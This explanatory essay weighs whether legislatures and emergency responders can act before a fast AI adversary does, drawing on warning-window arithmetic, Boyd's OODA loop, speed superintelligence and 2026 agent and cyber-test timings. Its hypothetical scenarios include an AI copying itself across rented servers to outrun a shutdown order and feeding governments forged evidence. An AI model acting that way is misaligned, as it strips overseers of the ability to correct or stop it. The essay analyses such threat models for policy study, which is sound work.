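# The speed of lawmaking and government response against fast-acting AI adversaries

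## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

Governments deal with new dangers mainly through laws, treaties and agency rules, which usually take months or years to make. An artificial intelligence (AI) system acting against human interests might do its damage in days or hours. Some people conclude from this mismatch that the human ability to organise a collective response offers no protection against advanced AI. This is the argument from speed, and it is part of a larger dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most kinds of thinking, and whether humans could keep control of it.

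The dispute often starts from the claim that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and that a superintelligent AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees or ants. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, gives a typical version, in which humans outcompete physically stronger animals but would be the cognitively weaker side against a superintelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the more modest lesson that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, and that humans should be just as careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves.

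Critics answer that the comparison gets the source of human power wrong. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can summon drinks from across the oceans. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, but he has inherited other people's discoveries and lives among people who coordinate through banks and instant messaging. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that symbolic language and cumulative technology were steps from nothing to something that no later species or machine can repeat. Chimpanzees lack the concepts to understand human politics, but humans can already use physics, economics and game theory to reason about minds more capable than their own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's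 *AI as Normal Technology*, reject ranking species by intelligence. They focus instead on power, the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans got theirs from technology, which now includes AI.

Another difference is that humans and AI systems can bargain, because they can communicate. In reply to the claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, and that humans do not hire them because the two cannot communicate.

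Proponents of the argument from speed can accept nearly all of this. Humans can plan, bargain and coordinate as no animal can, but a coordinated response is useless if it finishes too late. The critics also accept that speed can matter. Grace allows that AI agents might have substantial advantages over humans with tools in "responding to rapidly evolving strategic situations". Narayanan and Kapoor count speed among the important human limitations, though they think it irrelevant in most areas. They point out that when a task does require superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

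### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI systems could complete a harmful course of action quickly.
2. Human institutions respond slowly.
3. The warning window is shorter than the response latency. (The warning window is the time from the first detectable sign of a threat until the harm can no longer be stopped or undone. Response latency is the time from that same sign until a countermeasure takes effect.)
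4. Neither preparation nor delegation can close the gap.

Therefore human coordination gives no protection against such systems.

The conclusion does not follow merely from a fast attacker and a slow institution. Suppose an AI system could disable a power grid in an hour but first needed eight months of visible groundwork. A legislature that took six months to act could still stop it. The argument therefore needs premise 3, which compares the two durations. It also needs premise 4, because a government can reduce its latency by agreeing on a measure before any threat appears, or by authorising an official in advance to act without further approval.

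The conclusion of "no protection" also requires the window to be shorter than the latency for every threat that matters. If it is shorter for only some threats, coordination fails against those but may still work against the rest.

Many people who worry about slow institutions do not accept premise 4. Some see slowness as a reason to start preparing sooner. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the book's online supplement, is pessimistic about how humanity responds to shocks and cites the COVID pandemic. It recommends mobilising now, so that a response is ready if a frightening but survivable AI incident occurs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends early work on institutions, so that people need less time to get up to speed when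 crucial decisions arise.

The case for premise 4 rests on the difficulty of acting ahead of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies methods from safety engineering, which treat accidents as failures of control, to AI systems. One failure it lists is a controller slower than the system it controls. Such a controller cannot wait for feedback and react, so it may have to act on predictions, which may be poor when the system is complex and fast. A measure prepared in advance relies on this kind of prediction, because its drafters must guess what form the threat will take.

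### Response latency and the warning window

Response latency has four parts:

response latency = detection + interpretation + decision + implementation

Detection is the time between a sign appearing and someone noticing it. Interpretation is the time people need to work out what the sign means, including whether it is a false alarm. Decision is the time spent choosing a countermeasure and getting the necessary approvals, and implementation runs from approval until the measure takes effect. These stages resemble those of the decision cycle that the American military theorist John Boyd described. The total latency equals the sum of the four times only if each stage starts after the previous one ends, and it is shorter if stages overlap.

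A response counts only if it passes this test:

response latency < warning window

A response must come within the window to succeed, but a prompt countermeasure can still be the wrong one. The window and the latency both start when a sign first becomes detectable, whether or not anyone is looking. An AI system that conceals its activity delays the first detectable sign and so shortens the window. Poor monitoring lengthens the latency without changing the window.

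*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could detect loss of control from open sources, uses the similar idea of an "intervention window", the period in which a drift in an AI system's behaviour is detectable but not yet entrenched. Monitoring is too late once an agent has become effectively unstoppable. The study also gives a reason to expect detection and interpretation to be slow. AI companies, cloud operators and the firms that run models for customers hold the most informative signals, but they have no obligation to share them and do not always have an incentive to. Oversight bodies often lack the technical capacity and information to find the signals themselves.

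An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose an AI system begins copying itself onto rented servers in several countries, and after 30 days there will be too many copies for anyone to remove. The first traces sit in a cloud company's logs for 20 days before an engineer notices them. Analysts take 6 days to establish what is happening. A committee of governments takes 10 days to agree on a shutdown order, and data centres take 14 days to carry it out.

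| Stage | As things stand | Vote in 1 day | Better monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 days | 20 days | 5 days |
| Interpretation | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Decision | 10 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Implementation | 14 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| Response latency | 50 days | 41 days | 26 days |
| Inside the 30-day window? | No | No | Yes |

Cutting the vote from ten days to one makes the decision ten times as fast but shortens the whole response by only 18 per cent. Even with an instant vote, the response would come too late, because the other stages take 40 days. With better monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown, the response succeeds even if the committee still takes ten days to vote. Speeding up the decision would be essential, however, if the governments had to pass new legislation and needed 400 days for it, because the response would then be too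 late however fast the other stages were.

The window could be extended, though the example treats it as fixed. If the cloud company could freeze the suspicious accounts on day 21, the copying might slow down and the 30 days might become 60. A partial measure like this can give time for a fuller response even if it doesn't end the threat.

A related inequality appears in the literature. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "control lag", which occurs when

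τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

Here τ<sub>capability</sub> is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems, and τ<sub>response</sub> is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If a company gives its agents new tools every two months and evaluators need five months to test each addition, control lags. The inequality compares response time with the interval between changes, not with the time left before a particular harm becomes permanent, so a lag can last for years without any warning window closing. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the inequality does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new tools and the company can hold back deployment until the evaluators have finished.

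### Adversaries and loss of control

"Adversary" here means either a misaligned AI system or people who use an AI system to do harm. A misaligned system tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The word "adversary" does not imply hatred or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a badly specified objective can cause dangerous behaviour without any malevolence in the system. The two kinds of adversary can overlap, since, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a person might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be freer.

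Proponents of the argument worry most about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about its likelihood. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The point of no return is the moment after which no available human action would restore control. Under these definitions, control can be lost before the point of no return, when regaining it is still possible but extremely costly, and the warning window remains open during that time.

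Loss of control can occur without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly separates adversarial from accidental cases. Its accidental cases include many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, so speed can defeat human oversight even when no system is working against anyone. The paper proposes measures resembling circuit breakers for accidents and escalating responses for adversaries. The argument from speed fits gradual dependence poorly, because such dependence may go on for years without any single crisis.

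### Three kinds of speed gap

People who say that AI is "too fast" for human institutions may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that AI progress outruns regulation. Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, which would leave legislators writing rules for systems that no longer exist. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that adds to the problem. AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The term "control lag" belongs with this claim, which is about lawmakers and regulators falling behind over months and years.

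A different claim is that an AI attack moves faster than emergency response. This claim concerns hours and days, and the responders are security teams, cloud operators and officials who already hold emergency powers. The test against the warning window applies most directly here. The time a parliament takes to pass a statute matters little unless the responders lack a power that only a statute can give them. A country with a slow legislature can still respond quickly to emergencies, as countries do with fires.

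The final claim is that AI systems think faster than humans. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. Others put the ratio far higher. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Andrew Critch uses slowed-down footage of people to suggest how humans might appear to a much faster mind. A commenter there objected that a ten-million-fold advantage in processing speed need not bring a ten-million-fold advantage in capability, because a superintelligence may still have to work through physical processes that take as long for it as for anyone else. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that each experimental test and each mandatory authorisation imposes a delay that no amount of intelligence removes. The same paper lists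 machine-speed financial transfers and the reconfiguration of cloud systems with valid credentials as actions without a physical step to delay them. Fast thought therefore supports premise 1, that an AI system could finish a harmful course of action quickly, only where the action itself can also be carried out quickly.

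## The decision-cycle argument from military theory

Military theory offers a harsher version of the argument from speed than the warning-window test, which treats slowness as arriving late. In this version, the slower side does badly even while time remains, because it keeps responding to situations that no longer exist. The argument comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and US Air Force colonel whose ideas helped shape Marine Corps doctrine. Commanders and news anchors credited the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle", a phrase they owed to Boyd.

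Boyd presented his ideas in briefings, some hours long, and kept changing the slides. He never wrote a book. The main collection of his work is *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which Air University Press published after his death. It includes his 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation".

The theory grew out of air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that its pilot could make an attacker overshoot. In "Patterns of Conflict", his longest briefing, he extended the idea to conflict in general. He argued that to win, a side should act faster than its adversary can respond or, better still, "get inside" the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop.

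### Orientation and feedback

Observing means gathering information, orienting means making sense of it, deciding means choosing a course of action, and acting means carrying it out. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", because people act partly to find out whether they have understood the situation.

Boyd cared most about orientation, which his *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition) defines as the images and impressions of the world that people form from their genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and present circumstances. Orientation affects what people notice, which options they consider and how they act.

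The sketch Boyd presented in his final briefing, in 1995, connects the four activities with arrows running in several directions. Decisions and actions feed back into observation, and orientation directly guides both observation and action. For example, a driver who brakes when a child runs into the road goes from orientation to action without a separate decision. Popular diagrams instead show the activities as a circle, each starting when the last one ends.

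"Destruction and Creation" explains how an orientation changes. People form concepts of reality in order to act, and when reality seems to change, they must take those concepts apart and recombine the pieces. Richards and Rivera, in *The OODA Loop and Lean*, retell Boyd's illustration, in which someone builds a snowmobile from skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and tank treads, each taken from something else.

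A group that looks only at itself cannot do this well. Boyd argued from Gödel's proof in logic, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics that nobody can determine the nature of a system from inside it. He used the mathematics and physics very loosely, but the claim about organisations is plausible without them.

"Organic Design" also argues that a command system's speed comes mainly from trust and shared experience, which let people cooperate with few explicit orders. Boyd was disputing the belief that speed comes from better equipment. After failures such as the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, the armed forces had asked for more sensors, satellites and computers.

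### What the faster side gains

Operating inside an opponent's cycle means changing the situation before the opponent's response takes effect. The response then no longer fits the situation, and the opponent may not understand why. Boyd listed the intended results as uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, reads the list as a sequence in which each state is harder to recover from than the last.

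Suppose one side moves at noon every day. The other studies the situation on the evening of day 0, takes three days to decide and prepare, and moves on the evening of day 3. It then studies the situation again and moves on the evening of day 6. Each time the slower side moves, its information is three moves out of date.

| Day | Fast side's moves so far | Moves in the slow side's picture | Moves missing | What the slow side does |
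|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Prepares |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Prepares |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Acts on the day 0 picture, then looks again |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Prepares |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Prepares |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Acts on the day 3 picture, then looks again |

Each time the slow side acts, it does so without knowing the fast side's last three moves. The fast side looks at the situation each noon and acts a day later on what it saw, so it misses the slow side's latest move in only one of every three actions, or a third of a move on average. The fast side is three times as fast, but the slow side misses nine times as many moves per action. In general, if one side's cycle is *k* times as long as the other's, it misses *k*² times as many moves per action.

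A note in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, reproduced in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, attributes to Boyd the view that the faster side's advantage grows with each cycle. Speed alone does not make the advantage grow. In the table, the number of missing moves peaks at three in every cycle. The advantage grows if the fast side's gains accumulate, as captured ground does, or if the slow side becomes even slower. Boyd was counting on the second of these when he wrote of stretching out the adversary's time. If confusion adds a day to each successive cycle, the slow side acts on days 3, 7, 12 and 18, and its picture lacks three moves, then four, five and six.

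The table is also useful only if the missing moves affect the outcome. Suppose the slow side spends its three days preparing to destroy the only bridge that the fast side needs. The plan works unless the fast side crosses the bridge first, however many other moves it makes. The outcome then depends on whether the slow side's response latency is shorter than the warning window, and the slow side can lose without anyone being confused.

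### Objections to the loop

The British officer Jim Storr argues that armies do not go through a repeating decision loop. A division needs about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a strict loop would take at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr's explanation is that armies observe, orient and act continuously but make decisions only occasionally. In the calculation above, if the slow side keeps watching while it prepares and can amend its orders until the evening before it acts, its information would be one enemy move out of date instead of three.

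In *Goodbye, OODA Loop* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), retired US Army colonels Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff proposed dropping the loop when dealing with complex problems. Their main example is Iraq in late 2003, when American leaders saw crowds of unemployed Sunni men, concluded that unemployment was feeding the insurgency, and spent huge sums on works projects that did little to reduce the violence. Benson and Rotkoff thought the loop encouraged this mistake because it implies that enough observation will reveal a fixable cause. Where the outcome depends on the choices of everyone in a country, they wanted commanders to act first, observe the result and act again. They also wanted "red teams", groups assigned to challenge a staff's assumptions.

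Dave Lyle, an Air Force officer, replied in Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011) that Benson and Rotkoff had attacked the popular, circular version of the OODA loop. Boyd's own sketch already treats an action as a test, and a red team fits easily into orientation. Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd, makes a similar defence. Richards (2018) contrasts the familiar reading, "observe, then orient, then decide, then act", with what Boyd drew, and in *Boyd's OODA "Loop"* he denies that the loop is a model of decision making at all. Boyd's usage partly supports them. According to *Influence strategies*, Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" on its own on only 5 of the 319 slides he made before his last briefing, and almost always wrote of operating "inside" someone's loop.

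The defence is a sound reading of Boyd, but it weakens the argument from speed. The arithmetic in the table assumes that the four activities happen in sequence, so that each side has a single cycle time to compare. If the activities all run at the same time and feed into one another, as Boyd's defenders say, there is no such cycle time.

Other critics fault Boyd's history. He relied heavily on the German campaigns of the Second World War, and his sources included German officers and the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart. Stephen Robinson, a critic of manoeuvre warfare, argues that Liddell Hart revised his earlier theories after the war to include blitzkrieg, which inflated his own importance. One weakness in Robinson's case is that he counts any operation that aims to destroy the enemy's forces as attrition, whatever its method. But Boyd's own list of blitzkrieg results is also a reason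 for caution, because it records German successes in Poland, France and the opening months in Russia, followed by failures in Russia, North Africa and the Ardennes. An opponent with enough space and reserves could survive the early confusion and win later.

Boyd's followers also cite a business case. In 1981 Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Over the next eighteen months Honda introduced 113 new models to Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha gave up. Richards and Rivera present this as Honda operating inside Yamaha's loop. The faster company won, but it may have won because customers preferred the newer motorcycles rather than because Yamaha was confused.

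### Speed and initiative

Boyd's defenders argue most strongly that his theory was never about raw speed. Price distinguishes speed from initiative, the power that comes from timely decisions and actions and that leaves one side free to move while narrowing the other's options. An insurgent group can hold the initiative at a slower tempo than the army it is fighting by choosing when to fight and outlasting its opponent. According to American joint planning doctrine, commanders may also sometimes benefit from a slower pace. Price also cites the Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, who rejected the idea that superior speed in command is the essence of the theory.

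Orientation can matter more than speed even when information is plentiful. In the margin of a book about car manufacturing, Boyd wrote that the Japanese were "totally inside Detroit OODA loop", and he attributed this to their wider orientation. They understood American manufacturers, who did not understand them. General Motors had run a joint factory with Toyota since 1984 and could watch Toyota's methods every day. Yet by one account that Richards and Rivera quote, General Motors took 15 years to take the lessons seriously. Faster observation would not have helped, because the company lacked what Boyd in 1988 called agility, the ability to move from one orientation to another.

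A government that misunderstands an AI threat gains little from voting faster, because it will choose the wrong measure sooner. A government might also keep the initiative while moving slowly if it already controls things the AI system needs, such as electricity and data centres.

### A legislature against an AI system

*Boyd's OODA Loop* is written for leaders of teams in zero-sum conflict with other groups, where independence or survival is at stake. The stakes may be as high between a legislature and a hostile AI system, but the theory applies only if the two sides interact repeatedly, the fast side's moves invalidate the slow side's plans, and the slow side can become disoriented.

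In a crisis that lasted days, a legislature would barely interact with an AI system, because it might pass one emergency law or none. Security teams would respond to the system repeatedly. They might block a stolen password and see the system try another, then disconnect a server and find the system on a different one. Boyd's theory describes this kind of exchange well, and a system that acted in minutes could keep a human team permanently behind. The theory adds nothing to the analysis of a scenario in which an AI system does irreversible harm in a single step, since no further exchange follows.

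An AI system's moves are more likely to invalidate a government's plans when those plans are specific. An order to shut down ten named servers becomes useless when the system copies itself to an eleventh, but a law requiring every data centre to be able to cut off any customer within an hour still applies wherever the system goes. General rules can have gaps too. For example, a law that covers only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power misses a dangerous model trained with less. But such a gap usually arises because AI progress has outpaced regulation, not because an adversary made a move during a crisis.

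The condition about disorientation clearly holds for governments. In Iraq, American leaders kept to their theory of unemployment long after it stopped fitting events, and Benson and Rotkoff recall that the Defense Department banned the word "insurgency" for years. Boyd also advised attackers to break an opponent into "non-cooperative centers of gravity", parts that no longer work together. An AI system could attempt this by giving different governments conflicting evidence about who was behind an attack. It would not have to act fast, and taking longer to forge the evidence might make it more convincing.

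Defenders could also disorient an AI system by feeding it false information, for instance by planting fake credentials. The system may feel no fear or panic, but it still acts on its understanding of the situation, and speed does not protect it if that understanding is wrong. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO, warns that emphasising rapid action could worsen the effects of faulty observation and orientation. The warning concerns armed forces that use AI, but it applies equally to an AI system acting against people.

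Writers on strategy disagree about whether the loop applies at the level where legislatures work. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Commoncog's *Much Ado About the OODA Loop*, held that it can apply to the operational, strategic and political levels of war. Greenwood and Hoffman, in the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem, and propose a different cycle of discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. Lyle thinks fast decision loops suit tactics, while strategists must often force themselves to think more slowly and watch how events unfold.

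In Boyd's account of command, each level of an army, from the platoon to the whole theatre of war, has its own decision cycle, and the cycles get longer towards the top because commanders there have more to consider. He did not regard this as a defect. He advised centralising strategy, so that senior commanders set aims and allocate resources, and decentralising tactics, so that junior commanders can act on opportunities at once. An army loses its speed when the fast levels have to wait for the slow ones to approve each move.

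A legislature belongs at the slow end of this arrangement, setting the standing rules under which emergency responders act. If a legislature takes 400 days to pass a law and an AI system acts daily, then by the table's method the law is 400 moves out of date when it takes effect. That delay matters little unless the law was a reply to a particular move or responders were waiting for it.

Boyd described a military mission as a kind of contract, in which a subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and gets wide freedom in how to do so. He thought this worked only among people with a common outlook, and he quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt on officers who had received exactly the same training during long years of peace. The police forces, cloud operators and AI companies that would have to respond to a hostile AI system have no such shared training. Even with all the legal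 powers they needed, they could get in one another's way. For example, one team might wipe a server that another was watching to find out where the system would go next.

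## How fast AI systems can think and how fast they can act

In the decision-cycle arithmetic, the slower side's disadvantage depends on how many times faster the other side is. Some writers put that ratio as high as ten million for AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "speed superintelligence" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the book in defining it as a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works far more quickly. Such a system need not have any insight that a person could not eventually reach. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

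The effect of faster thinking would depend on how much thinking limits the pace of events. In *Superintelligence*, an essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, faster thinking would speed up nearly everything, but the effect would be much smaller if most plans are held up mainly by something other than thinking.

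### Processor speed and thinking speed

Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. At one billion switches a second, the ratio is ten million. Andrew Critch used this figure with the slow-motion footage, asking readers to imagine AI technology deciding and acting ten million times faster than people for a year. The machines would live through ten million subjective years, while humans would seem as still as plants or rocks.

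At that ratio, one second for a person would be like 116 days for the machine. The video slows people down far less, by only about 26 times according to one reader's calculation from the frame rates. Critch tried the argument on roughly 30 people, showing half of them the video, and found that those who watched it spent considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. The comparison holds people's attention, but that isn't evidence that the ratio is right.

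A ratio of hardware speeds is not a ratio of thinking speeds, because a transistor switching is not a thought. The chip in a pocket calculator switches far faster than any neuron and cannot plan a shopping trip. What matters is how many machine steps, one after another, it takes to do the work of one neural step:

thinking-speed ratio = hardware-speed ratio ÷ successive machine steps per neural step

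If hardware steps are ten million times as fast as neural steps, a machine that needs one hardware step for each neural step thinks ten million times as fast as a person. If it needs 1,000 hardware steps, it thinks 10,000 times as fast, and if it needs ten million, it thinks no faster than a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the middle case in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They allow 1,000 successive transistor operations for each neural spike and still get a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human. The 1,000 operations cover carrying the information in a spike, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps that computation takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in sequence, because brains do most of their work in parallel.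 They offer the 10,000-fold figure to illustrate what physics permits once people know how to make computers do the right kind of calculation, not to forecast how fast any particular AI system will run.

The brain is also harder to match because its billions of neurons operate at once, while a computer with too few circuits must do some of that work in sequence. Current language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch and multiply billions of numbers, and the fetching often takes longer than the multiplying.

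### Steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

Commenters replying to Critch pointed out that even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments, shipping, construction and other people. One also noted that the energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times as much energy.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Amdahl's law works for any plan in which one part speeds up and the rest does not:

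new duration = old duration × (physical share + thinking share ÷ speed-up)

The "physical share" here means every step that faster thinking leaves unchanged, including waiting for people.

Suppose a plan takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are physical work. If an AI system thinks 1,000 times as fast, the thinking takes about two hours. The physical work still takes 10 days, so the whole plan takes just over 10 days and is finished about ten times as fast. Thinking ten million times as fast would save only about two more hours.

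| Physical share of a 100-day plan | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 days | 50 days | 50 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1% | 11 days | 1.1 days | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| None | 10 days | 2.4 hours | 0.9 seconds |

The enormous ratios therefore matter only near the bottom of the table. An attack carried out entirely through computers belongs there because its physical share is tiny, though not zero. A message to a server on another continent and back takes about a tenth of a second, which would feel like eleven and a half days to a mind running ten million times as fast as a human one. An attack that needed 10,000 such exchanges in sequence would take about 17 minutes, however clever the attacker was.

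The table assumes that the physical share stays fixed, but Forethought gives reasons it might shrink. Researchers with abundant AI labour could replace some experiments with simulations and reuse old data. They could also put enormous effort into designing the few remaining experiments, and run more of them in parallel. In the 100-day plan, a better design might cut the ten physical days to four. Forethought still expects physical work to slow technological progress, and expects mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

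Forethought also argues that the slowest fields do not hold back the average, so a century of progress could fit into a decade even if medicine made no progress. This argument applies less to a single plan, which has to wait for its slowest necessary step. But an attacker can choose between plans. If one plan needs a factory and another needs only stolen passwords, a system that needs to act quickly will choose the one that needs passwords. Defenders should therefore expect fast attacks to involve a smaller share of physical work than human projects usually do.

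### How fast AI agents worked in 2026

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to translate a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, called Bun, into the programming language Rust. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, took 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

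In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, and the agents wrote out every step so that a program could check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the result is 13 million lines long and that people had expected the job to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, one mathematician held a five-year grant for the same work.

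These are very large gains in calendar time, about 33-fold for Bun. They combine three factors:

calendar speed-up = speed per worker × ratio of workers × ratio of hours worked

For most of the translation, Sumner ran 64 agents. If the small human team would have had four engineers, each working 40 hours a week, the agents outnumbered them 16 to 1. Because agents do not sleep, each could also work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as long. Those two factors multiply to 67, twice the actual gain. If all 64 agents were busy for the whole 11 days, each accomplished about half as much per hour as an engineer. They were surely not all busy throughout, and if 16 were active on average, each accomplished about twice as much per hour as an engineer. On either assumption, most of the gain came from the number of copies and the hours they worked.

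At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or 20 per agent, but Sumner says none of the code worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours. Preparation, testing and cleanup filled most of the rest of the project. By Amdahl's law, even instant translation would have left about nine days of work.

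Token counts give a rough measure of speed per step. Willison (2026) reports that the Bun project produced 690 million output tokens. Over 11 days, that is about 730 tokens a second, or 11 for each of the 64 agents, which is perhaps three times as fast as a person talks. The agents also took in 5.9 billion tokens of new material, which works out to nearly 20 times an ordinary reader's pace for each agent.

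Together, the Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens, or 6,300 a second. If there were 60 of them, each wrote about 100 tokens a second, roughly 30 times the speed of human speech. Tokens are a poor measure of thought, and these averages include idle time. Even so, the measured speed advantage per agent is tens of times, far less than 10,000 or ten million times.

Copying speeds up work more, and it is also easier to extend. Training a new engineer takes years, but an AI company can start another copy of a model whenever it has a free chip. In the Edge version of Bostrom's 2009 essay, each copy begins with all the knowledge its predecessors built up. But copies get in one another's way, as people do. In the Bun project, agents sharing a workspace began undoing one another's unfinished changes within about two minutes, until Sumner banned the commands that caused this. Several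 early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

The records show the agents working without rest. Between two and three in the morning on 6 May, the Bun agents saved 306 sets of changes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the proof, has similar entries from the middle of the night. It also shows why planning around an AI system's expected pace can be risky. On the morning of the fifth day, the proof agents' shared plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major step, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

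Both projects were well suited to speed. The agents could use a program to check at once whether a proof was valid, and Bun came with about a million automatic checks. Few harmful plans produce feedback this quick and reliable. An AI system trying to deceive a government, for example, might wait weeks to learn whether it had succeeded.

Breaking into computer networks is closer to the favourable case, since an intruder usually learns quickly whether an attempt has succeeded. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times:

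| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A median run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, before most of a company's staff were back at work.

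The conditions behind these times favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An intruder that had to avoid notice might work more slowly, and defenders could remove it partway through. The test therefore measures how long the attack takes when nobody responds, which is still useful because a response has to finish before the attack does.

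Attacks outside the laboratory are speeding up too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An organisation that used to have weeks to fix a known weakness may now have much less time.

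### Harms that could take hours, weeks or years

How long a harmful action takes depends mostly on the physical and human steps it still requires. The durations below are rough estimates for an AI system about as capable as those seen in 2026, or somewhat more capable, and assume nobody intervenes.

| Harmful action | What it has to wait for | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a network, stealing or deleting data, moving money | Network delays, access to accounts | Hours to days |
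| Writing a large new program to support an attack | Testing and correction | Days to weeks |
| Recruiting helpers or turning public opinion | Other people's time and trust | Weeks to months |
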